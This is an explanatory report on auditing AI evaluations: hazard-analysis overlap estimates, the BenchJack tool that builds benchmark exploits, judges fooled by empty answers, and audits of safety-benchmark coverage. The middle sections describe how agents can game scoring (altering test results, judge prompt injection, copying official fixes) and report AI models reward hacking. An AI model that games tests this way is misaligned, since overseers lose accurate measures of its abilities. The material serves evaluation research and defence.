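| STPA and FMEA on automatic brakes (Sulaman and colleagues) | 22 and 21 | 13 | 30 | 36 |
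| Two FMEA teams on antibiotics (Shebl) | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| SWIFT and FMEA on warfarin (Potts and colleagues) | 61 and 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |

By this estimate, each antibiotics team found about a third of the possible failures, and both together found just over half. The estimates are sensitive to how matches are counted. For the warfarin service, the simple formula would have given about 265 risks if Potts and colleagues had accepted only full matches, and about 150 if they had counted every partial match as a full one.

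The formula also assumes that the two teams search independently, which is rarely true. Suppose the system in the first example really has 60 failures, but only 36 of them are visible in the design documents that both teams received. The teams find 24 and 18 with 12 in common, as before, so they still estimate 36 in total and conclude that six remain, when the true number is 30. The warfarin workshops had the same problem, since the estimate of 190 covers only failures that somebody could find with that diagram, and it largely leaves out communication with family doctors.

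The estimate can be too low even if the teams share no documents and never speak to each other, because some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose that 20 of the 60 failures are obvious and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 40 are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team finds 18 obvious failures and 4 obscure ones, or 22 in total. The lists have 16.2 obvious failures and 0.4 obscure ones in common. The estimate is then

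22 × 22 / 16.6 ≈ 29,

which is less than half of the true total. The teams have found about 27 different failures and believe that they are nearly finished, while some 33 remain.

Both problems have the same mathematical form. Let p and q be the average chances that team A and team B find a failure, and let c be the covariance of those chances, which is positive if the failures that one team is likely to find are also the ones that the other is likely to find. For long lists, the estimate is then approximately

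N × pq / (pq + c).

If c is zero, the estimate is correct. In the example, pq is 0.134 and c is 0.142, so the estimate is slightly under half of N. The teams can't calculate c from their two lists, because it depends on the failures that neither found.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams' lists overlap too little. A team of pharmacists and a team of laboratory staff may find different failures because of their training. Strict matching also reduces the overlap, as does adding failures that could never happen, since two teams are less likely to invent the same failure than to find the same real one.

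A large estimate is therefore more useful than a small one. If the formula estimates that half of the failures are missing, the team has good reason to keep looking, once it has checked that the gap isn't just a result of strict matching. If the estimate is only six, the teams may have been thorough, or they may have made the same assumptions.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could run this check with little extra work. If the electronics shop from the pre-mortem example has eight people available for a hazard analysis, it can split them into two groups of four, keep the groups apart until both have finished, and count the overlap before merging the lists. It should also give the groups different material. One could start with the design of the customer-service agent, and the other with support tickets and published incidents from similar products. The overlap would probably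 shrink, and the estimate would be harder to interpret. But the aim is to find more failures, and the second group might find some that the design documents leave out.

Developers can also copy the comparison with incident reports. An outside team that knows the product but not its history could analyse an older version, and the developer could then count how many of that version's recorded incidents are on the team's list. Somebody who did not take part should match the incidents to the list, under rules the developer sets beforehand, because the score in the antibiotics study depended heavily on a single decision.

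The percentages from the hospitals don't apply to language models. Medical staff had used these antibiotics for years and could name the steps in the process, but a language model has no list of parts with known ways of failing. An FMEA can cover the tools, classifiers and databases around a model, but the model itself would be one component with a very large number of possible failures. This makes N hard to define, because "gives bad advice" can be counted as one failure or a thousand. N also changes whenever the developer updates the model, so an estimate for one version may be wrong for the next.

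Using language models for the analysis creates another difficulty, because two copies of the same model have the same training and will tend to list the same hazards. In the extreme case, every hazard on the shorter list is also on the longer one. If the lists have 45 and 183 entries, as the average lists from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did, the formula gives an estimated total of 45 × 183 / 45 = 183 hazards, which suggests that none are left to find.

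People at the same company can have this problem too. Two teams at Anthropic would probably both have assumed that its hacking tests were offline. Their lists might have overlapped a great deal, and the formula would then have given a low estimate of the failures remaining. A team that asked the outside partner how it had set up the network would have been more likely to find the open connection.

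## BenchJack and the red-teaming of evaluation metrics

Pre-mortems and hazard analyses start with a system and ask how it could fail. Metric red-teaming starts with a metric that the team already plans to use. Testers leave the metric and its pass mark as they are. If M(b) is the score of a behaviour b and t is the pass mark, they look for a b such that

M(b) ≥ t, but the quality that M stands for is absent.

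If testers find even one behaviour that passes the metric but lacks the quality it is meant to measure, they have proved that a pass doesn't guarantee that quality. Failing to find one proves much less, since other testers might have succeeded. Testers also need a way to know that the quality is absent without relying on the metric. The easiest way is to choose behaviour that can't have it, such as never attempting the task.

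### An agent that does nothing

The simplest search tries only one behaviour, returning nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of trying this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests and a program scores the outcome. On the airline tasks, an agent that gave only empty responses passed 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

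Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise these and refuse, but the benchmark also gives credit for silence, so only the other 62% of the tasks can show whether an agent is useful. An agent that solved half of those but wrongly tried to grant every impossible request would score 31% and rank below one that does nothing. The benchmark could fix this by requiring the agent to give the customer the right reason for refusing. Dropping the impossible requests would be a worse fix, because an airline needs an agent that knows when to refuse.

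Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed scoring. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, one of the benchmarks they examined, without resolving any tasks.

### How BenchJack searches

BenchJack automates the search for higher-scoring tricks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built it at the University of California, Berkeley, to audit benchmarks for AI agents. It directs a coding agent, in their experiments Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages:

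1. **Reconnaissance.** The coding agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how the scoring works, including every point where the scoring program uses something that a tested model can influence.
2. **Flaw scan.** It compares this map with eight known classes of flaw, and records where each suspected flaw is and how serious it looks.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that stands in for the tested model, runs the benchmark, and revises the program to raise the score.

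The stand-in must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing it beforehand. It may use only the information and actions a real model would have during the test. Wang and colleagues chose the score as the target because it is easy to verify, whereas an expert would have to check a list of suspected flaws one by one.

| Class of flaw | Design error |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment |
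| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs text from the agent as code |
| Judge prompt injection | An AI judge can mistake the agent's answer for instructions |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes if it merely contains the right words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Part of the scoring gives credit without a real check |
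| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

The widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench scores agents on test results that they can alter. It gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project, applies the agent's fix, and runs the project's tests. These tests run in the same environment as the agent's code, and the scoring program accepts whatever results they produce. The benchmark first restores the known test files, which undoes any edits the agent made to them. But it leaves other files that the agent has added, and some of those can change how the test software reports its results. An agent that has fixed nothing can therefore appear to pass every test. Restoring a longer list of files would reduce the problem without removing it, because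 the results would still come from an environment the agent can alter.

### Ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks for coding, web browsing, desktop work and similar tasks. It reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903 tasks.

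The scores are much better evidence than the number of flaws, because other researchers can check the scores by running the exploits. Some of the 219 flaws may not be exploitable. Most affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, so fixing dozens of the single-task flaws could leave the score almost unchanged.

A real model may be able to exploit less than the reported 100% of tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. On tasks that an AI judge grades, the program standing in for the tested model also supplied the judge's answers. On some others, a stand-in website supplied the content that the scoring program checks for. A real model normally controls neither the judge nor the website.

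All ten benchmarks were either in regular use by leading AI developers or among the newest for coding, and these flaws had remained despite ordinary use. It is less clear how many flaws BenchJack missed, because it was not tested on a set of deliberately planted flaws.

### Repairs and fresh audits

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and its list of flaws. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found a way to exploit every one.

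| Benchmark | Tasks exploitable at first | After repair and a fresh audit |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The exploitable share fell by more than half for only the first four benchmarks in the table. A developer who tested the repairs by rerunning the original exploits would have seen results near zero on almost every benchmark and might have declared all ten safe.

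Repairs mostly worked when the scoring program read data produced outside the agent's control. When the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, the agent could usually get around the repair. The repair to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, partly worked. Afterward, BenchJack could exploit none of the 465 tasks in languages other than Python, but it could still exploit 171 of the 266 Python tasks.

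The researchers put the four more securely designed benchmarks through three rounds of repair and audit. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Zero means that BenchJack found no exploits, but some may still exist. Claude Code played both attacker and defender, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles, just as two copies of a model may miss the same hazards when they list them.

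The study measured how many tasks remained exploitable, but not whether honest work still passed. Some repairs could have made honest work more likely to fail. In MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions, one repair requires them to beat the gold-medal score instead of equalling it. In one competition that score is 1.0, the maximum, so even a perfect entry now gets silver. Wang and colleagues count this repair as a success because it stopped the exploit. In OSWorld, an agent must now take at least three other actions before it can declare a task impossible. This rule fails an honest agent that recognises the problem and reports it immediately, while BenchJack satisfied the rule by waiting three times. A team that repairs a metric should therefore also check that some work known to be good still passes.

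### Exploitable and exploited

A flaw in a benchmark distorts its scores only if a model exploits it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to create. Their results therefore don't imply that the published scores on nine benchmarks are worthless. Actual score inflation can be much smaller than exploits make possible. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that faulty string matching in WebArena inflated agents' scores by 5.2%, though that figure covers only one of the benchmark's flaws.

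Models sometimes game their scores without being asked to, which researchers call reward hacking. One incident that informed BenchJack's classes involved IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. They also cite a 2025 report by METR that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of evaluation runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, links METR's cases to one type of research-engineering task, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. It also warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate.

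Other measurements are lower and vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that the training contributed to the exploits, but the comparison covers only two models.

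*OWE-Bench* (2026) searched all 2,912 trials of fourteen models on long engineering tasks for attempts to game the score. Language models read every trial, and people confirmed each case included in the count. The search found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%, and the highest rate for any one model was 5.3%. Only eight of the 38 trials earned any reward from gaming, and removing that reward changed no model's rank.

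*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out. This count includes any model that tried at least once, so one that did so in a single run out of 200 would qualify. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems and continued even though the researchers had closed off the usual sources of answers. The study did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

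These results suggest that gaming is uncommon on most tasks but can still distort a comparison. If a model honestly solves a share s of the tasks and successfully games a share g of the rest, its score is

s + (1 − s) × g.

A model that solves 58% of tasks and games 15% of the rest scores 64.3%, which ranks it above a model that solves 62% and never cheats. Gaming concentrated on the hardest problems affects the tasks meant to separate the best models.

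Small errors in a benchmark can also change its rankings when nobody is gaming it. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which incorrect fixes passed on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench problems. They report that faulty tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

### What OpenAI's audits found

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but not because models were gaming it. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI's audit found that incorrect solutions could pass the tests for over half of the problems it sampled, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) instead describes tests that reject correct solutions.

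The audit covered 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Since OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

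OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the official fix or specific wording from the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

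A search for flaws in the scoring code would not have revealed contamination, because the code can be correct even when the model was trained on the answers. To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models about the official fixes, varying its approach over 15 turns. This also tests whether the score is valid, but it examines the model instead of the scoring program.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This time, some of the faults did let bad work pass. Human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, while an AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished can pass such a test, so dismissing a loophole because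 no model would cheat may mean overlooking the honest mistakes that also get through it.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Testers can also try empty answers on judge models. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave judges answers such as "Yes" and "Sure" to questions that required something else. Some judges accepted many of these answers even though they had the correct answer for comparison, notably Llama-2 70B, which agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers.

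Stronger judges had the same weakness a year later. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers containing only punctuation. Two large open models accepted 60–90% of answers containing only an opening phrase, with no reasoning after it.

Developers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on a sample of real answers. If the sample contains no empty answers, the judge could agree with people 95% of the time and still accept every empty answer. Teams can easily add empty, repetitive and irrelevant answers to the sample, and should repeat the test whenever they change the judge. Newer models may reject the answers that fooled these older ones, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports training judges that mostly do. But BenchJack's repairs show why it is also worth trying new answers.

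A model can learn to give empty answers when a judge supplies the reward in training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a model discovered on its own that near-empty answers earned rewards and ended up producing little else. Training exposed the flaw in the metric, as red-teaming would have, but it did so in a model that the developers wanted to use.

Whether training finds a loophole depends partly on how often the model comes across it. The expected number of rewarded responses is

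N × p × a,

where N is the number of responses during training, p is the share that use the loophole, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) set up a test in which a model used a loophole in about 4% of its responses and the judge accepted about 10% of those. The researchers expected about one rewarded response in each of 300 training steps. That total was similar to the number at which a model had exploited an earlier judge, which they had built with a flaw.

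One rewarded response per step implies about 250 responses per step, or 75,000 in all. If the model used the loophole only once in a million responses, the expected number of rewards would be 75,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0075, so the model would almost certainly never discover it during training. By this estimate, a model is far more likely to discover by chance that an empty answer is rewarded than to discover one of BenchJack's more elaborate exploits. However, a capable agent that can read the scoring code doesn't have to rely on chance.

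Developers should therefore prioritize loopholes in metrics that they also use as rewards or that staff use to tune a product. A team that keeps whichever prompt scores highest may unintentionally choose one that exploits a loophole.

### Metrics after release

The do-nothing test also works on a product's monitoring suite. The online electronics shop planning a customer-service agent could connect its dashboards to a program that answers every message with "Thank you, I've taken care of that" and does nothing else. The program would respond quickly, send no requests that could fail, and never transfer a customer to a human, so three of the shop's five planned metrics would look excellent. The judge model checks for courtesy and compliance with policy, so it might pass the program too. Customers who had asked a question might give poor ratings, but those waiting for a refund would not yet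 know that anything was wrong.

In the pre-mortem, someone had to imagine a payment system that accepts refund requests but never pays. The do-nothing test exposes much of the same weakness without anyone thinking of that cause. It also shows the need for a check on whether the agent did what it told the customer it had done.

Testers can also attack an alarm's threshold. Suppose the shop's alarm goes off when more than 1% of conversations fail, and 0.9% of conversations are in Portuguese. The agent could fail all 180 of these conversations each day without setting off the alarm. A separate failure rate for each language would reveal the problem. The testers would then have to look for other groups that the overall rate could hide, such as customers with a particular type of account.

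This is harder than testing a benchmark, because real conversations don't come with correct answers. The testers need staged requests with known outcomes, such as a refund request from a test account that is owed a known amount. Some metrics depend on how people react. To test user approval, which misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, the testers would need real people to rate the bad behaviour. A program that goes undetected by the dashboards in a test shows that the failure would go unnoticed, but not that the real agent is likely to fail in that way.

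### Failures with no metric to attack

Metric red-teaming requires an existing metric. The shop's testers could attack all five of their metrics without learning that none checks whether a customer owns the account they want to change. They might notice the gap by chance while devising an attack, but the method doesn't require them to look for it.

A broader audit can catch some of these problems. BenchJack's last class of flaw includes internet access that a task doesn't need, so a similar audit of Anthropic's hacking tests might have exposed the open connection if the auditors had examined the environment itself. Even then, they would have found it by working through the checklist rather than by attacking the score.

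OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, which the company supplements with monitoring and adversarial auditing. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI had concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also evaluates its internal monitors through tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

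The audits of traffic matter because a monitor can judge everything it reads accurately and still not receive some of the activity it should cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test by outsiders. One of its aims was to estimate how much of the work done by OpenAI's AI agents was being monitored.

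## Audits of what AI safety benchmarks cover

A coverage audit starts from a list of failures, so it can reveal a failure that no metric measures. Most published audits of AI testing examine public benchmarks because companies rarely publish their full monitoring suites. A developer could use the same procedure on its own suite.

### Filling in the table

The auditors list the failure modes and the metrics. For each pair, they record any evidence that the metric would respond to the failure. Most pairs have none, and the auditors look for failures where there is no evidence that any metric would respond. For the online electronics shop's customer-service agent, part of the result might look like this, showing only the most promising metric for each failure.

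| Failure mode | Most promising metric | Evidence that it responds | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent freezes | Response time | The alarm went off when engineers paused a test copy | Covered |
| The agent is rude | Judge model | The judge flagged 45 of 50 planted replies | 90% |
| The agent misstates the returns policy | Judge model | The judge flagged 15 of 50 planted replies | 30% |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Judge model | None | Untested |
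| The agent lets a stranger change an account | None | None | Empty |

The judge may miss a leaked address, because it grades courtesy and compliance with the shop's policies and may have no information about whose address it is. The team may still mark this untested row as covered by mistake, because the judge reads whole conversations.

The list of failures can come from an existing document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Comparing OpenAI's tests with that list before the GPT-4o update would have shown that none of them covered sycophancy.

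### From ticks to a percentage

If a suite has a metric for eight of ten equally important failure modes, its nominal coverage is 80%. Suppose testers then plant examples of each failure. They find that the metrics detect four of the eight failures 90% of the time and the other four only 30% of the time. Real coverage is

(4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 48%.

If failure i has weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the suite detects it with probability dᵢ, coverage is the sum of wᵢ × dᵢ. Counting a failure as fully covered because it has a metric assumes that the metric detects it every time.

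Equal weights are rarely right either. If the two unmeasured failures account for half of the expected harm and the other eight share the rest equally, coverage drops to 30%. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most test only predefined risks. They also show how much weighting can matter. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of prompts for sexual content and 85% of prompts about violence and extremism. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it did not refuse by how common such requests are in a public collection of real conversations, the result for sexual content was about ten times that for violence and extremism. (A table in the main text swaps some of these figures, but the appendix is correct.) The collection may not represent all users, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

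Detection rates are meaningful only when they are measured on enough planted failures. If a judge catches 9 out of 10 planted failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 98%. If it catches 45 out of 50, the range narrows to about 79–96%.

Where testers plant the failure also matters. The shop's judge reads only 200 of 20,000 conversations a day. If testers give it the rude replies directly, they learn how well it grades but don't test the sampling. If the agent is rude in 1 conversation in 1,000, or 20 a day, the judge reads one of these every five days on average, so the 90% in the table is a poor guide to how soon anyone would act.

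### Planting failures in a running system

*REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) gives the best evidence on how far the failures that tests are marked as covering differ from the failures they detect. The researchers had language models write 180 sets of 30 test scenarios for AI agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, under US or Vietnamese rules. A judge model read the scenarios and predicted which of five faults each set should expose. The researchers then wrote the five faults into an agent's instructions (engineers call this fault injection), ran the scenarios, and had the judge check which faults showed up.

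For scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4, the judge predicted that the sets would expose weaknesses to attack 67% of the time, but they did so 20% of the time. For calculation errors, it predicted 20%, but the actual rate was 38% because a faulty calculation also affected answers to unrelated questions. Across all types of fault, the prediction was wrong in about a third of cases.

A financial expert reviewed 25 of the judge's ticks without seeing its verdicts and rejected seven. The rejected ticks were typically for scenarios that touched on the fault's topic but didn't make a faulty agent behave differently from a sound one. For example, one planted fault made an agent apply a $15,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions instead of the required $10,000. A scenario with a $20,000 deposit involves the right rule, but the faulty agent reports that deposit correctly. Only a deposit between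 the two thresholds exposes the fault.

The expert also checked 50 cases in which the judge had found no coverage and agreed with the judge on all of them. In this study, the judge was therefore more reliable when it found no coverage than when it found some. A team looking for blind spots can start with the gaps the judge found, then test each of its findings of coverage.

Luong and Sanyal later repeated part of the test with a newer agent, in US insurance only. Predictions matched results 53.6% of the time, compared with 54.9% expected by chance. Two runs of the same scenarios agreed 91.7% of the time, so randomness in the agent's answers explains little of the mismatch. The study had no fault-free agent for comparison, so some of the faults counted as exposed may have been ordinary mistakes.

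The items on a checklist can also be wrong. Luong and Sanyal wrote a checklist of 125 legal requirements and later found that 24 of them misstated the rule in force, as did seven of the 25 planted faults. A developer that used such a list without correcting it could get full marks for testing a rule that doesn't exist.

### The limits of planted failures

Planted failures tend to resemble those that the suite's designers already had in mind. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), which tests software for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges this. Its test suite came with ten types of planted fault, so the experiment measures whether the checks "catch the faults they were built to catch". If the same team writes the metric and the planted failures, a 90% detection rate partly measures how consistently the team thinks. A developer can reduce this problem by having people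 who have not seen the metrics write the failures.

An audit can also take the failures it tests for from real incidents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes and plants one fault for each, such as secretly replacing the component that a search system uses to match texts. These failure modes have all occurred in practice, but a suite that catches all 23 faults could still miss other kinds of failure.

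*CatchBench* (2026), which studies how early a monitor can catch an agent's failure, uses artificial faults because there are too few labelled real faults of the kind it needs. Artificial faults can be too easy to detect if the editing leaves traces, so *CatchBench* tests whether a simple program can use such traces to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. It also has people judge whether a sample of the faults looks real. *CatchBench* reports that realism is still undetermined for one of its two sets of faults. A developer that skips these checks may overestimate how well its monitors detect failures.

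### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues asked which kinds of risk the field as a whole neglects. They searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers that introduced a safety benchmark, and coded the benchmarks in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches added no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to confirm this. One author coded each benchmark and another checked it. They treat the exact counts as indicative.

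They sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether anyone understands it.

| Risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know of it and understand it | 170 | Toxic language in response to fixed prompts |
| Testers know of it but do not fully understand it | 33 | New ways of getting around a model's safeguards |
| Other researchers understand it, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | Poor performance on data unlike the training data |
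| Nobody foresaw it | 2 | Groups of AI agents copying one another's behaviour |

Within these groups, they single out weaknesses in how models use tools, errors that arise over several steps of reasoning, and harms that fall unevenly on vulnerable people. Another gap, common to all the groups, is that 143 of the benchmarks (68%) test a single isolated exchange. An audit could therefore count manipulation as covered even if the benchmark for it would miss a model that manipulates people gradually over a long conversation.

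The imbalance arises partly because researchers have to know what they are looking for when they write a fixed set of prompts. Most benchmarks will therefore fall in the first group, however imaginative the researchers are. The small number in the last group may be evidence that benchmarks are a poor tool for finding unforeseen failures and that developers need other methods to find them.

Yu and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should try anyway. One of the two in the last group used language models to write the test questions and found behaviour such as sycophancy. OpenAI's experience showed that a failure can be found this way and still have no metric in a developer's release process.

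### Benchmarks for AI agents

Agents can delete files or send money, so they can fail in more ways than a chatbot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It counts how many are mainly about each of ten risks, and some benchmarks count towards more than one risk.

| Risk | Benchmarks |
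|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour, such as acting on invented facts | 0 |
| Damage to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in ways that break the rules | 4 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 5 |
| Misusing tools | 5 |
| Escaping human control | 6 |
| Leaking private data | 6 |
| Corrupted memory | 7 |
| Harm from several agents interacting | 9 |

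Seven benchmarks touch on reliability, but none systematically tests whether an agent that behaves safely once will still do so when the user rephrases the request. The three benchmarks that cover damage to surroundings all involve robots in simulated homes.

Some of the rows with higher counts also have gaps. Six of the seven memory benchmarks deal only with memory, and all six test whether an attacker can plant something in it. None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, although this has happened in practice. If the auditors had given forgetting its own row, that row would have been empty. Any coverage percentage depends on how the rows are divided, so two percentages are comparable only if they use the same list of rows.

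One author filled in the table, and three language models then checked it for errors. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the table's reliability, because the models could see the existing answers.

### Whether benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues also ranked models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

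W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S measures how far the models' rank totals spread around their average. Each model's difference from the average is squared, and S is the sum. If every benchmark gives the same ranking, W is 1. If the rankings cancel out completely, it is 0. Four random rankings give 0.25 on average.

For the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks, Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse which models look safe.

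The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. On InjecAgent, a test of hidden instructions, ten of the 11 models failed no cases and the other failed one case in 50, so the benchmark's results give little basis for ranking them.

The results on AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, are also odd. Its attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet none of InjecAgent's attacks worked on these models. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to capable models following every instruction they read, and note that the results were consistent across the benchmark's settings. But the results would be just as consistent if the scores had been recorded the wrong way round, so that 100% meant every attack failed. Reversing the scores would also change AgentDojo's correlation with ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet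 targets, from −0.53 to +0.53. This is only a possible explanation, but anyone relying on the low W should rule it out first.

One reversal doesn't involve AgentDojo. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 42% of the time, by far the highest rate of any model, but Maverick had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. The two benchmarks test for different failures, so a model's good score in one row of an audit is weak evidence of how it will score in another.

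### Benchmark questions and EU risk categories

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when they assess severe risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) audited six benchmarks against these 22 categories in *Bench-2-CoP*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read 194,955 questions from the benchmarks and mark which categories each question tested.

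On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. (A question can count towards several categories.) Five categories had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict with other AI systems

There were five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 on hacking.

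Several of the larger counts are overstated. The model marked 9,502 questions as testing whether an AI can process images, sound or video, but most only describe such material in words. The 813 questions on misalignment come mostly from philosophy exams, which test knowledge of ethical theories rather than how a model behaves. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions as relevant to losing control of an AI system, and these 813 make up all but 31 of them.

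The row for using capabilities harmfully may contain fewer relevant questions than it appears to. Nearly all of its questions come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions written by experts. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing this tendency, and the same number as testing for hallucination. It may have applied the two labels as a pair without classifying each question separately.

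The researchers checked Gemini against experts on a sample of 597 questions and found good agreement. But if a category has 17 questions in 194,955, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the check can't show how well Gemini recognises the rarest categories. The zeros are still believable, because general-knowledge exams and questions about social bias are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself.

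The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Prandi and colleagues did not include biosecurity tests from SecureBio among the six, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported results from those tests. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential evaluations. Their figures therefore show that a developer can't use these six benchmarks alone to demonstrate compliance, but not that developers leave the other risks untested.

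### How a benchmark can mislead its readers

A row that has a metric is still poorly covered if the metric is unreliable. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audits benchmarks with a method called BenchRisk, adapted from a risk procedure that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for information security. The paper draws on the documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong conclusion about a model, and 196 precautions against them.

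BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Precautions can lower either or both, and a benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in severity × likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune a model to it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark intended for business decisions, restricts how often developers can run it, which cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

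BenchRisk converts the points to scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, where 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, followed by the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI with 61. MMLU, a widely used general knowledge exam, averaged 40, and the lowest average was 13. Most benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, which measures how long a benchmark stays informative. Academics usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train models on them. Sixteen benchmarks had no precaution against defining their task so broadly that they couldn't cover it.

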